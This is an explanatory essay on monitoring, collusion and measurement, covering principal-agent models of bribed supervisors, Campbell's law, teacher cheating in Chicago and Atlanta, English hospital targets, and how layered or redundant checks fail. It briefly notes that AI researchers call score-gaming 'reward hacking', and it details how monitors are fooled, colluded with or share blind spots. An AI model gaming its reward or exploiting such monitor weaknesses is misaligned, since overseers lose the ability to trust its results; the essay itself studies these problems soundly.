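Suppose Ann can send an outside engineer to some of the jobs on which the surveyor reports no proof. The engineer doesn't know the building and finds hidden proof only half the time, but when he does, Ann fines the surveyor $200. If she checks 60 per cent of these jobs, a surveyor who hides proof expects to lose 0.6 × 0.5 × $200 = $60. The contractor can offer him at most $60 to hide it, so Ann doesn't need to reward him for reporting it.

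An honest surveyor reports no proof on 70 of every 100 jobs, so the engineer makes 42 visits. At $20 a visit, he costs Ann $8.40 a job, which is less than the $18 she was paying in rewards. At $60 a visit, he costs $25.20 a job, and she should keep paying the rewards. The second layer saves her money at any price below about $43 a visit. It would save her more if proof were more common, because she would avoid paying more in rewards and have fewer reports of no proof to check.

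If the arrangement works, the surveyor hides nothing, so the engineer never catches him hiding anything. Even if the engineer is incorruptible, Ann then cannot tell whether he is checking diligently or staying at home, which is the same problem she originally had with Bob.

Harsher penalties for the agent have limited benefit because they also increase what he gains by hiding evidence. Suppose Ann fines the contractor $50 whenever the surveyor proves that he lied about the floor. Hiding the proof is then worth $150 to the contractor, and the surveyor's reward has to rise from $60 to $90. Kofman and Lawarrée find that, because of this effect, the principal should stop short of maximum deterrence even if she can impose any punishment. But they also find that auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose, so a very small fine wouldn't work either.

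Preventing collusion may also cost more than tolerating it. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996), the principal doesn't know whether her auditor is honest, so a reward for refusing bribes also goes to auditors who would have refused them anyway. If four surveyors in five are honest, the rewards cost Ann $18 a job, while without rewards the dishonest fifth cost her an average of $6 a job (0.2 × 0.3 × $100). Tolerating collusion is worthwhile only as long as the honest surveyors stay honest when they see what their colleagues earn.

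A monitor's mistakes are another reason to tolerate some collusion. *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy* (Che, Huang and Zhang, 2021) studies a supervisor who watches two workers and sometimes gets a random result. Reporting those results faithfully would punish some people who worked, and a side deal can correct the error. The principal does best to tolerate certain deals when the supervisor is moderately accurate, but to prevent them all when she is very accurate.

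### When the evidence can be forged

Ann's reward works because the surveyor cannot fake a sound floor. A police officer rewarded for each driver he reports may refuse bribes from drivers who ran a red light, but he may also falsely accuse drivers who didn't.

In *Bribery vs. extortion*, Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008) examine a subtler case, in which the supervisor can forge evidence only with the agent's help. For example, a police officer might need a drunk driver's help to swap the driver's blood sample. Suppose a worker earns a $100 bonus if his supervisor proves that he worked. If the supervisor finds no evidence either way, the two can forge the proof and share the $100. The employer can prevent this by paying the supervisor $100 for reporting that he found no evidence.

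But that payment lets the supervisor threaten a worker who really did work. Unless the worker hands over the bonus, the supervisor will suppress the genuine proof and collect his $100. This is *extortion*, and a worker who expects it has no reason to work. The threat would not be credible in Tirole's model, because nobody there can forge evidence. The principal therefore has no need to pay for an empty report, and the supervisor gains nothing by suppressing proof.

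The employer can prevent both bribery and extortion only by paying the worker as much when the supervisor finds nothing as when he finds proof of work. An idle worker whom nobody catches then earns the same as a diligent one. Khalil and colleagues conclude that the employer usually does better to pay the worker nothing when the supervisor reports finding nothing, and to let the worker and supervisor forge proof. If they split the $100 evenly, a worker without genuine proof keeps $50, while a worker with it keeps $100, so there is still some incentive to work. In the model, the employer should never allow extortion, because it penalizes workers who did what she asked.

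This conclusion is about the employer's wage bill and leaves out any harm that bribery does to others. It also fails if the worker can bargain hard enough to keep the whole $100. Where possible, it is safer to make the evidence harder to forge or suppress, for instance by putting a camera at the traffic light.

Even when there is no hard evidence, the principal can still benefit from what the supervisor and the agent don't know about each other. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) shows that a supervisor remains useful as long as he is unsure of the agent's costs. If he doesn't know how much his silence is worth, he may ask too much for it, and the deal falls through. The best supervisor in the model knows something about the agent's costs, but not everything. If he knew nothing, he would have nothing to tell the principal,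 and if he knew the costs exactly, he and the agent could act as one person.

### Paying the monitor not to look

The surveyor and the contractor can also make their deal before the inspection. Suppose neither has seen the floor yet and inspecting it would cost the surveyor $6 in time and trouble. There is a 30 per cent chance that an inspection will cost the contractor $100, so he would pay up to $30 to avoid it. At 60 cents on the dollar, that payment is worth $18 to the surveyor. If the surveyor inspects instead, he expects $18 in rewards, or $12 after subtracting the $6. He therefore takes the deal, even though the $60 reward was just large enough to stop him from hiding proof he had already found.

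To prevent the deal, Ann must raise the reward to $80. The surveyor then expects $24 from inspecting, or $18 after his costs. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, reach a similar conclusion by adding advance deals and a cost of supervision to Tirole's model. Their principal prevents advance deals by increasing the difference between what she pays for evidence and what she pays for an empty report. She can ignore the threat of these deals if supervision costs little and is likely to produce evidence. In Ann's case, if an inspection cost the surveyor 30 cents, the necessary reward would rise by only a dollar.

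### Telling the monitor the secret

A surveyor who has agreed not to look will fail a planted test just as a lazy one would, as long as nobody warns him about it. Rahman's contract also requires that nobody warn Robinson, because it pays him when his report matches the owner's secret request to Friday.

Suppose Friday tells Robinson every morning what she asked for. On a day when Robinson has orders to watch, he can now rest and still give the right answer, which brings him the same $2 on average as before, plus a rest worth 1. Friday can rest too, because Robinson will report that he worked. On a day when the owner asks him to work, his expected payoff rises from 1 to 2. Nobody works and nobody watches, yet the owner pays as much as before and every report matches her request. (The audit firm KPMG obtained a secret of this kind when it got hold of its inspector's confidential list of audits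 to be examined.)

Rahman concedes the weakness and offers several replies, one of which is that Friday's message is only talk. If Robinson expects the message to be meaningless, he will ignore it, and Friday then has no reason to send a truthful one. So the contract can survive, but both men would be better off if they began to trust each other, and people who work together every day have many chances to start doing so.

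A better reply is to change the contract so that Friday also earns money if he was asked to shirk and Robinson, who was told to watch him, wrongly reports that he worked. This gives Friday some reason to mislead Robinson, who then has less reason to believe him. But Rahman admits that nothing can stop Robinson from paying Friday to tell him the truth. He adds that with a second worker, one could design a contract that resists collusion, and that collusion threatens many other contracts too.

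In a 2009 version of the paper, Rahman works out when secret contracts can withstand collusion. Roughly, any disobedience by any group must change the odds of the reports that the principal receives. The Robinson and Friday example fails this condition. If both men rest and Robinson repeats the owner's request back to her, she receives the same reports she would have received from two honest men, so no payments based on those reports can treat the two cases differently. She needs evidence that the pair do not control, such as a count of finished goods.

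### Favours, friendship and fees

Collusion inside organizations probably relies more on favours than on cash bribes. Tirole thought most hidden rewards were non-monetary because money is too easy to use as evidence. Workers reward a lenient foreman by not striking or complaining. Defence contractors give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with, and can always say they hired them for their talent. No court will enforce such exchanges, so they depend on trust or on the two sides meeting again. An official who hopes for a job may go easy on a contractor without the two ever discussing it.

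A surveyor may also collude out of friendship, without being paid. If he values a dollar in his brother's pocket at 60 cents, then reporting that his brother's floor is sound means losing satisfaction worth $60 to him. Ann has to offer the same $60 reward as before, but a search of the surveyor's bank account would find no bribe.

Dependence on a client's fees can be far more expensive to counter. Suppose the contractor chooses and pays the surveyor, who expects ten more jobs from him at a profit of $50 each. A damaging report could then cost the surveyor $500, and Ann's $60 would do little to offset that. He could protect his future work by giving the contractor the benefit of every doubt, without taking a bribe or deliberately lying. Ann would do better to choose and pay the surveyor herself. The same reasoning is the usual argument against letting companies hire their own auditors.

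## What does Campbell's law say about audits?

Even if Ann chooses and pays the surveyor herself, she has to judge his work somehow. Suppose she counts the floors he inspects each week and renews his contract when the count is high. He will inspect more floors and spend less time on each. The count becomes a less reliable measure of how hard he works, and his inspections get worse.

The psychologist Donald Campbell stated this pattern as a law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a paper mostly about how to find out whether social programmes work. He argued that the more officials use a number to make decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

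Campbell counted this as two laws, and police statistics illustrate both. Some American police departments came under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved. Officers could improve the figure by not recording a complaint until the crime was solved, which distorted the statistic. The pressure also corrupted the justice system, because burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to unsolved burglaries, apparently including some they had not committed.

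Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but some of the anecdotes are good. In Chicago, elaborate precautions protected the vote count and very few protected the census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs and money, while officials had until recently made little use of the census. In Texarkana, schools paid private firms according to their pupils' gains on a test. The firms taught the answers to questions on the test, and argued that raising that score was the agreed goal. (AI researchers call similar behaviour in their systems *reward hacking*.)

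People often confuse Campbell's law with Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart drew from Britain's failure to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. In his 1984 wording, a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it" for purposes of control. This can happen without anyone falsifying a number or doing their job worse.

Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed at least 215 of his patients. Judging from the old records, statistical monitoring of deaths would have flagged him in 1988. But *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) points out that if Shipman had known about the monitoring, he would probably have kept the deaths below the threshold. The death count would still have been accurate, but it would not have exposed him.

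### Paying for half a job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give a mechanism for the second of Campbell's laws, and it needs no dishonesty. They use the example of a teacher who divides her time between basic skills, which a test measures, and reasoning, which it doesn't. Her pay is

*w* = *αx* + *β*, with *x* = *t*₁ + *ε*

where *β* is her salary, *x* is the test result and *α* is the bonus per point. The result depends on *t*₁, the hours she gives to basic skills, and on luck, *ε*. The hours she gives to reasoning, *t*₂, do not affect her pay.

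Suppose that without a bonus the teacher spends ten hours a week on basic skills and ten on reasoning, because she cares about both. Extra work on one tires her for the other, so for every two hours she adds to basic skills, she drops an hour of reasoning. A bonus of $3 might then move her to 14 hours of basic skills and eight of reasoning. She works harder and the scores go up, but her pupils get less practice in reasoning.

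Whether the bonus is worthwhile depends on what the lost hours were worth. Let *B*₁ be the value of an extra hour of basic skills, *B*₂ the value of an extra hour of reasoning, and *k* the hours of reasoning that each extra hour of basic skills displaces. If the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus is

*α* = *B*₁ − *kB*₂

Here *k* is one half. If an hour of basic skills is worth $6 and an hour of reasoning $4, the bonus should be $4. If an hour of reasoning is worth $12, there should be no bonus, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. For a teacher who dislikes risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom divide the whole expression by a number that grows as luck affects the scores more, so a noisier test should carry a smaller bonus.

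In the extreme case, the teacher cares only about her total hours, not how she divides them. With any bonus, however small, she then spends all her time on basic skills, while on a fixed salary she is willing to divide it as the school asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in this case if the job is worthless without the unmeasured part. They suggest that homeowners seldom pay builders a bonus for finishing on time because the builders would then take less care and be less courteous.

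Weak incentives are therefore best when an important part of the job is hard to measure, competes for time with the measured part, and gets done to some extent without a bonus. Bob fails the last condition because he would not count the till at all for a flat wage. If the two tasks helped each other, for example because teaching reasoning made basic skills easier to teach, *k* would be negative and the bonus should be larger. A school could also split the job, paying one teacher by results to teach basic skills and another a fixed salary to teach reasoning.

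### Teachers who changed the answers

A teacher can also raise the score without teaching anything. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for cheating by teachers in Chicago's public schools, using pupils' answers to every question on a yearly multiple-choice test from 1993 to 2000. They combined two signs of cheating. The first was a jump in a class's scores one year followed by a small rise or a fall the next, as one would expect if the pupils had not learned anything. The second was odd patterns in the answers, such as many pupils giving the same block of answers, or missing easy questions and getting hard ones right.

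Odd answers and large jumps in scores can each appear by chance, and in ordinary classes the two had little to do with each other. But among the classes with the oddest answers, large jumps suddenly became much more common. Jacob and Levitt treated the excess as cheating and estimated that it occurred in 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms a year.

In spring 2002 the school system let them check the method by retesting more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions a few weeks after the ordinary test. The table gives average gains since the previous spring, in points. The citywide average gain in reading was 14.3.

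| Classrooms | Gain on the ordinary test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Likely cheaters (reading) | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Large gains but normal answers (reading) | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths together) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The suspected classes lost their entire advantage, while the classes with apparently good teachers kept theirs. This back-check is strong evidence that the method finds real cheating, though it misses a lot. When Jacob and Levitt altered answer sheets themselves, they detected the changes less than 60 per cent of the time if they changed six answers for half of a class, and 4 per cent of the time if they changed three answers for a quarter of a class. The detection rate was even lower when they scattered the changes at random, as a teacher who knew about the method might do.

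The timing of the cheating fits Campbell's law. Until 1996, teachers and parents used the scores mainly to see how children were doing. Then the city began to put schools on probation for low reading scores and to make pupils in some grades repeat the year if they failed. In classes one standard deviation below average, one of these policies raised the chance of cheating on a given test by about 0.4 percentage points and the other by about 0.65, compared with an overall rate of 1.1 per cent. Cheating did not change significantly in classes one standard deviation above average, where the policies posed little threat. A school on probation could eventually lose all its staff, but the city had not yet done this to any elementary school, so the threat alone seems to have been enough to increase cheating.

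### Targets in English hospitals

From 2001 the British government gave every hospital trust in England a yearly rating of zero to three stars, based largely on targets for waiting times. It later rated ambulance services too. The ratings appeared in newspapers, and managers of zero-star trusts could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood called the system "targets and terror" and compared it to Soviet production targets.

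They found cheating like Chicago's. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and in about a third of the services someone had "corrected" slower times to bring them under the limit. Emergency departments had a four-hour limit. Officially, 96 per cent of patients got through in that time in 2004–05, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had.

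They also found that effort shifted away from work that had no target. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count toward the target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and probably more.

The trusts supplied much of the data the government used to judge them, but nobody audited the figures systematically. Bevan and Hood mention the suspicion that ministers preferred not to look because they also benefited from good figures. In the Soviet Union, the officials who supervised factories depended on the same output figures as the factories did, and they tolerated or even encouraged false reports.

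Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the reported improvement was real, but later studies suggest that much of it was. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that even the most dramatic corrections would have improved a service's figures by at most 6 per cent, but actual gains were as large as 20 per cent. Wales had the same eight-minute target without the star ratings, and its ambulances reached fewer than 60 per cent of life-threatening calls in time. The comparison is imperfect because English services differed fivefold in the share of calls they classed as life-threatening. The cheating also came back in Wiltshire, where by 2006 control-room staff had altered the times of nearly 600 urgent calls, up to three years after inspectors identified the service as one of the worst offenders.

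In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) compared waits for planned operations in England with those in Scotland, which had no such regime. They found that the targets shortened the average wait by 13 days, with larger reductions among the longest waits. Some hospitals had manipulated their lists by suspending or removing patients, but Propper and colleagues found no sign that this harmed patients' health or that other kinds of care suffered. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008) reaches a similar conclusion about waiting times using both published and unpublished data, so doctored official figures probably don't explain all of the reduction.

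The most surprising result comes from *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023), which estimates that the four-hour target in emergency departments cut waits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected and cut their death rate over the next 30 days by 14 per cent. Gruber and colleagues had no region without the target to compare with, so they used the large spike in patients leaving just before four hours to estimate what would have happened without it. Hospitals also admitted some patients to a ward apparently just to meet the target. But Gruber and colleagues attribute the fall in deaths to the shorter waits, because deaths fell most among the kinds of patients whose waits fell most.

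The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates in *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* that the target led to about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. That figure depends on staff not having picked healthier patients to hurry through, but the hurried patients were similar to the others on the characteristics the researchers could check.

A target can invite cheating and still do more good than harm. Campbell's law includes no estimate of how much corruption to expect, and the amount seems to depend on how close the measure is to the intended outcome. A hospital that really shortens its waits does some good whatever its motives, because a long wait is itself bad for a sick person, whereas a higher test score is of little use to a child who has learned nothing.

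### Checking the paperwork

Campbell wanted more outside evaluators like the one that exposed the firms in Texarkana, but his law applies to their verdicts too, because people use those verdicts to make decisions. An auditor can be in the same position as Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher. Her boss can count the forms in her file but can't measure the time she spends thinking about what might be missing from the accounts. If her promotion depends on the file, she will spend less time on that thinking. American audit firms face similar pressure, since they now receive inspection scores of their own. Audited organizations face it too. In Chile, public agencies facing audits held fewer auctions because an auction gave the auditors more steps to check.

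Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing as a whole had drifted this way. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. From the 1980s, British governments gave hospitals, schools and other bodies more freedom to manage themselves and demanded more proof that they were spending public money well. Audits of every kind multiplied.
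2. Nobody can observe directly how much assurance an audit provides, because a clean report may mean good accounts or a poor audit.
3. Auditors cannot afford to examine everything, so they examine the organization's own system for checking itself. Power calls this "control of control".
4. An auditor can check such a system only if it leaves records, so organizations produce written objectives, procedures and indicators to make themselves auditable.
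5. Staff then either keep this paperwork separate from their real work or let it change the work to suit the audit.

Power concludes that an organization can satisfy its auditors with a good system on paper, whatever the system achieves. In the restaurant, an auditor might ask Ann whether she has a procedure for counting the till. She shows him a folder of sheets signed by Bob, and the auditor ticks the box, though Bob may not have counted the till all year. If the theft is later discovered, people usually demand another audit because, by the second premise, it is hard to tell whether the existing ones were any good.

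The main criticism of Power is that his claim is much broader than his evidence. He groups company audits, school inspections and hospital reviews together, and he does not measure how much useful work the paperwork displaced. The third premise also describes a practice that is often sensible. Nobody can check a bank's millions of payments one by one, and an auditor who tests the bank's controls and a sample of payments may find more errors per hour than one who checks only payments.

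The English hospitals partly support Power's argument. They had many inspectors and auditors, but hardly anyone checked whether the reported waiting times were accurate. However, Bevan and Hood's remedy was more auditing, this time of the data, along with random visits and face-to-face conversations. If they are right, a principal can resist the drift towards paperwork by sending someone to look at the work directly.

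### Two inquiries in Atlanta

In Atlanta, the test scores proved unreliable, and so did a later inquiry into them. Beverly Hall, who ran the city's public schools from 1999, set each school yearly targets on the state test. Schools that met their targets earned bonuses, and principals who kept missing them could expect to lose their jobs. Scores rose, and in 2009 a national association named Hall superintendent of the year.

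By then the local newspaper was questioning some of the gains. In early 2010 a state agency published an analysis of erasures on the answer sheets. It flagged 58 Atlanta schools because answers had changed from wrong to right unusually often. The state told the district to investigate.

A commission of local business and civic leaders conducted the district's inquiry. It hired a test-security company to study the statistics and the audit firm KPMG to interview staff. In August 2010 the commission reported that the serious problems were concentrated in 12 schools. It referred about 100 employees for further investigation, but found no evidence of a coordinated effort across the district.

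The governor, Sonny Perdue, considered this inadequate and appointed two former prosecutors, Michael Bowers and Robert Wilson, to start again. In 2011 they reported cheating at 44 of the 56 schools they had examined. They named 178 teachers and principals, 82 of whom had confessed. At one school, staff had taken answer sheets to a teacher's house and spent part of a weekend changing them. Bowers and Wilson concluded that Hall knew or should have known about the cheating. She denied it, and died in 2015 before she could stand trial. A jury convicted 11 other former employees of racketeering that year.

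Both inquiries began with the same erasures, but they had very different powers. The commission's interviewers could only ask questions, and a teacher who admitted cheating would have been informing on superiors who still ran the schools. Bowers and Wilson could issue subpoenas, and they had dozens of state agents. Lying to those agents was a crime, and the agents could use one teacher's confession to question the next.

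The inquiries also differed in independence. The commission depended on the district's cooperation, and its members came from the civic and business circles that had celebrated the rising scores, though its list of referrals shows that it was not simply a whitewash. Bowers and Wilson reported to a governor who had less to lose from bad news about Atlanta. Because the inquiries differed in both power and independence, we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

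Better statistics alone might not have been enough to detect the cheating. Jacob and Levitt's method uses the middle of a district's own distribution to estimate what honest classes look like, so it works only if most classes in the district are honest. In a district where most schools had cheated, the cheating could have looked normal.

But some of Atlanta's progress may have been real. Its pupils also improved on a separate national test that outsiders administered and that had no consequences for their teachers.

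## Do more layers of checking catch more faults?

The usual argument for adding a layer of checking is that the next checker may catch what the last one overlooked. In Atlanta, for example, a second inquiry found cheating that the first had missed. How much another layer adds depends on why the earlier check missed the fault.

Suppose staff steal from Ann's restaurant 100 times in a year. Five of the thefts are skimming, which no count of the till can reveal. The other 95 are thefts of recorded cash, and anyone who counts the till misses 20 per cent of those, at random. One checker then misses 24 thefts (5 + 0.2 × 95). A second who counts again brings that down to 8.8, and a third to about 5.8. A fourth saves Ann less than one theft a year, and a hundred checkers would still miss five. In general, *n* layers miss a share

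*b* + (1 − *b*)*m*ⁿ

of all faults, where *b* is the share in a blind spot common to every layer and *m* is the share of visible faults that each layer misses. Extra layers shrink only the second term.

Staff who know how Ann checks have a reason to switch to thefts that her checkers can't see, such as skimming. If half of all thefts are now skimming, three layers of checking miss about 50 per cent of thefts, while a single layer would miss 60 per cent. The second and third checkers together catch only about another 10 per cent of thefts, so they are now poor value for money.

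The share can mislead, though, because it can reach one half in two ways. If the thieves switched methods, there are now 50 skims a year instead of five. If most of them gave up and the old skimmers carried on, there are only ten thefts a year in total, and Ann is far better off. In both cases her checkers catch fewer thieves than before, and she may take that as a sign of success.

### Twenty-seven programs

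The figure of 8.8 also assumes that Carol is no more likely to miss a theft if Bob missed it. This assumption can be wrong even if the two never speak. Suppose a fifth of the visible thefts are hard to spot, and each checker misses 80 per cent of those but only 5 per cent of the easy ones. Each checker still misses 20 per cent overall. But both miss the same theft about 13 per cent of the time, rather than the 4 per cent expected if their misses were independent, because they tend to miss the same hard cases. In the extreme case, a shared blind spot, a theft is so hard to spot that every checker misses it.

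Software engineers have tested how independent real failures are. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, gave students at two universities one specification for a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

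Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and programs from both universities shared faults. Some students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results when a computer rounds its numbers. The student with the most professional experience of such systems made several of the same mistakes as the others.

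A second program was still worth having. The published failure counts imply that a single program failed on about 700 cases in a million, on average, while two picked at random both failed on about 13. So the second program would have been right on 98 per cent of the cases that the first got wrong. If the failures had been independent, both programs would have failed together on only about one case in three million. An engineer who multiplied the two failure rates would therefore have expected the pair to be about 35 times more reliable than it was.

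These were short programs by students, and Knight and Leveson argued only that nobody should rely on the multiplication, not that the method is useless. They later published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* to answer advocates of N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that the question has become practical again because language models make extra versions easy to produce. Versions written by AI models may share errors too.

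The 28th program was the final check in this experiment. If it had shared a fault with all 27 others, no test would have exposed it. Knight and Leveson thought this very unlikely and pointed out that such a fault would only strengthen their conclusion.

Dependence between parts is hardest to measure in the systems where safety matters most. American regulators require each safety-critical element of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Nobody can test a part for that long. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains that engineers test each of a pair of redundant parts for a shorter time and multiply their failure probabilities, which assumes the parts fail independently. Testing the pair together would avoid the assumption but would also take too long. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification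 of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reach the same conclusion about separately written software.

### Two nurses, one dose

Human checkers can also influence one another. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient gets it, at least for dangerous drugs. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies of the practice, only three of them good, and found little compelling evidence that it significantly reduces errors.

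The largest trial covered 129,234 doses on three wards for elderly patients. Recorded errors fell by 29 per cent, from 2.98 per thousand doses with one nurse checking to 2.12 with two. A second checker who independently missed a fifth of the errors would have cut them by 80 per cent. The comparison is rough because the trial relied partly on staff to report their own mistakes.

A smaller trial used a simulated patient and planted two errors. With a single check, 9 per cent of nurses noticed a wrong dose and 54 per cent noticed a wrong drug. With a double check, 33 per cent noticed the wrong dose and all noticed the wrong drug. This apparently large benefit is uncertain because the trial had only 43 pairs of nurses and the two groups handled different drugs. In a Finnish hospital, observers found that the odds of an error were less than half as high when two nurses checked. But careful nurses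 may be both more likely to ask for a second check and less likely to make mistakes.

Few of these studies recorded whether the second nurse worked independently. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses on children's wards and found that they nearly always double-checked when required but rarely did so independently. Most checks were *primed*, meaning that one nurse gave the other the information to be verified, for instance by reading out a dose she had just calculated. Errors were no rarer or less serious with primed checks than with a single check. A double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours of work per thousand doses.

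Koyama and colleagues list other reasons why two nurses may be less than twice as effective as one. Checking becomes automatic, each nurse relies on the other, and a junior nurse may not correct a senior one. A newer review, *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), adds interruptions, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a second nurse. It also notes that researchers often count a check as done if someone documented it, which doesn't show how well it was done.

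The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organization, argued in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously* that a shortage of good studies is no evidence against independent checks. That is a fair point, since Westbrook and colleagues mostly observed checks that weren't independent. But a hospital that orders independent checks will probably get primed ones unless it gives nurses the time and space to check independently.

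### Landau and Sagan

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for duplication in government in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He began with an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder, because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. He then cited the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown how to build a reliable machine out of unreliable parts, in reply to reformers who wanted to abolish overlapping offices as waste. Landau wrote that an organization could get "geometric increases in reliability" by adding spare parts one at a time.

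His second argument doesn't depend on the multiplication. An organization with only the minimum number of parts cannot detect its own errors, because it has nothing to compare itself with. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) gives a modern example. The US Department of Defense was paying more than $400 million for an average rocket launch, and only learned that a launch could cost less than $100 million after SpaceX built a competing rocket.

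Landau's critics point out that offices, unlike machine parts, respond to one another. Ting (2003) notes in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* that earlier work had taken the agencies' behaviour as given. After the September 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less safe. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy* reprints his three reasons.

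A backup can itself cause a disaster. Downer illustrates this with imaginary engines that fail on one flight in ten, where one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. If the plane can fly on a single engine, it is lost on about 2.8 per cent of flights with two engines and 3.9 per cent with four. Boeing used a similar calculation, for far more reliable engines, when it decided to give the 777 only two. Adding guards carries a similar risk, because any new recruit might secretly work for the attackers.

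Sagan's next reason is shirking, since guards who know they have colleagues may leave the work to them. The nuclear security analyst Matthew Bunn replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that the outcome depends on how much they shirk. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn also calculated the results if each added guard instead lowered it by 15 per cent of its current level, or by 5 per cent. The table shows the chance, in per cent, that at least one guard does the job.

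| Number of guards | Minus 15 points each time | Minus 15 per cent each time | Minus 5 per cent each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | 84 | 87 | 92 |
| 3 | 83 | 90 | 97 |
| 4 | 76 | 92 | 98 |
| 5 | 56 | 92 | 99 |
| 6 | 0 | 91 | 99 |

There was no public data showing which column is closest to the truth. Bunn doubted the first, because many sites employ many guards and their managers evidently don't believe that effectiveness collapses at six. He added that a large force can require two people to be present at critical points at all times, and that guards are less likely to run away if they expect to win a fight. He proposed finding out with mock attacks, which American nuclear plants already had to undergo.

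Sagan's last reason is that people take more risks when they believe they have a backup. Two rubber rings sealed a critical joint in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rocket. On the eve of the launch in January 1986, four senior managers at the rocket's manufacturer wanted to postpone because of the cold, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold stiffened both rings, and the shuttle exploded. Other writers blame pressure to launch or a gradual acceptance of risk, so the case doesn't prove Sagan's point. Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three mechanisms on a computer in *How a System Backfires* and found that this kind of overconfidence did not by itself make extra guards counterproductive.

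Landau seems right about rivals whose results somebody can compare, such as two rocket makers. Sagan's warning applies better to people who share one task and will share the blame, such as two nurses checking the same syringe.

### What a chain aims at

Both nurses look at the same medicine, but in many chains each monitor looks mainly at the verdicts of the monitor below. Suppose Bob keeps his job only if Carol agrees with his reports, and Carol keeps hers only if Dan agrees with her. In a doubtful case, Carol tries to predict what Dan would say, and Bob tries to predict what Carol would say, so Bob is also, in effect, nearly always predicting Dan.

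Dan can have this influence by reviewing only a few cases. If Bob makes 8,000 reports, Carol reviews one in 20 and Dan reviews one in 20 of her reviews, Dan looks at just 20 cases. As with the smuggler's fine, Bob will behave if the chance of a review, times what he would lose, exceeds what he gains by cheating. If skipping a count saves him $10 worth of effort and losing his job would cost him $500, any chance of review above 2 per cent will deter him, so Carol's 5 per cent is more than enough. This works only if Bob can't guess which reports she will pick and the loss is real. If he could easily find another job and would lose only $100, Carol would have to review more than 10 per cent of his reports.

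With layers, a principal can afford a skilled and expensive top auditor, because a few reviews can discipline the checkers who give thousands of verdicts. The chain's verdicts may even settle close to that auditor's judgement, except where lower layers misunderstand it.

But the threat works only on faults that a review can expose. If Dan just recounts the till, neither frequent reviews nor harsh penalties will deter skimming. For the chain to deliver what Ann wants, Dan must have some chance of seeing every kind of fault she cares about, including kinds that nobody has tried yet. He doesn't have to see every case, because even one surprise count of the steaks each month could deter some skimming. He must also pass good work. If he treats every free coffee as a theft, the waiters will stop giving them to regular customers, even if Ann likes them to do it. And he must report what he sees,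 although nobody in the chain checks whether he does.

### What different checks can repair

Ann could make her layers less alike by replacing the third till count with a count of steaks. Suppose it reveals nothing about recorded cash, but can detect four fifths of the skimming and misses 20 per cent of what it could detect. When only five thefts in 100 are skimming, Ann now misses 5.6 thefts instead of 5.8, which hardly seems worth the trouble. When half the thefts are skimming, she misses 20 instead of 50. A trial run before the waiters had adapted would have persuaded her not to bother. (They may adapt again, by skimming only on drinks.)

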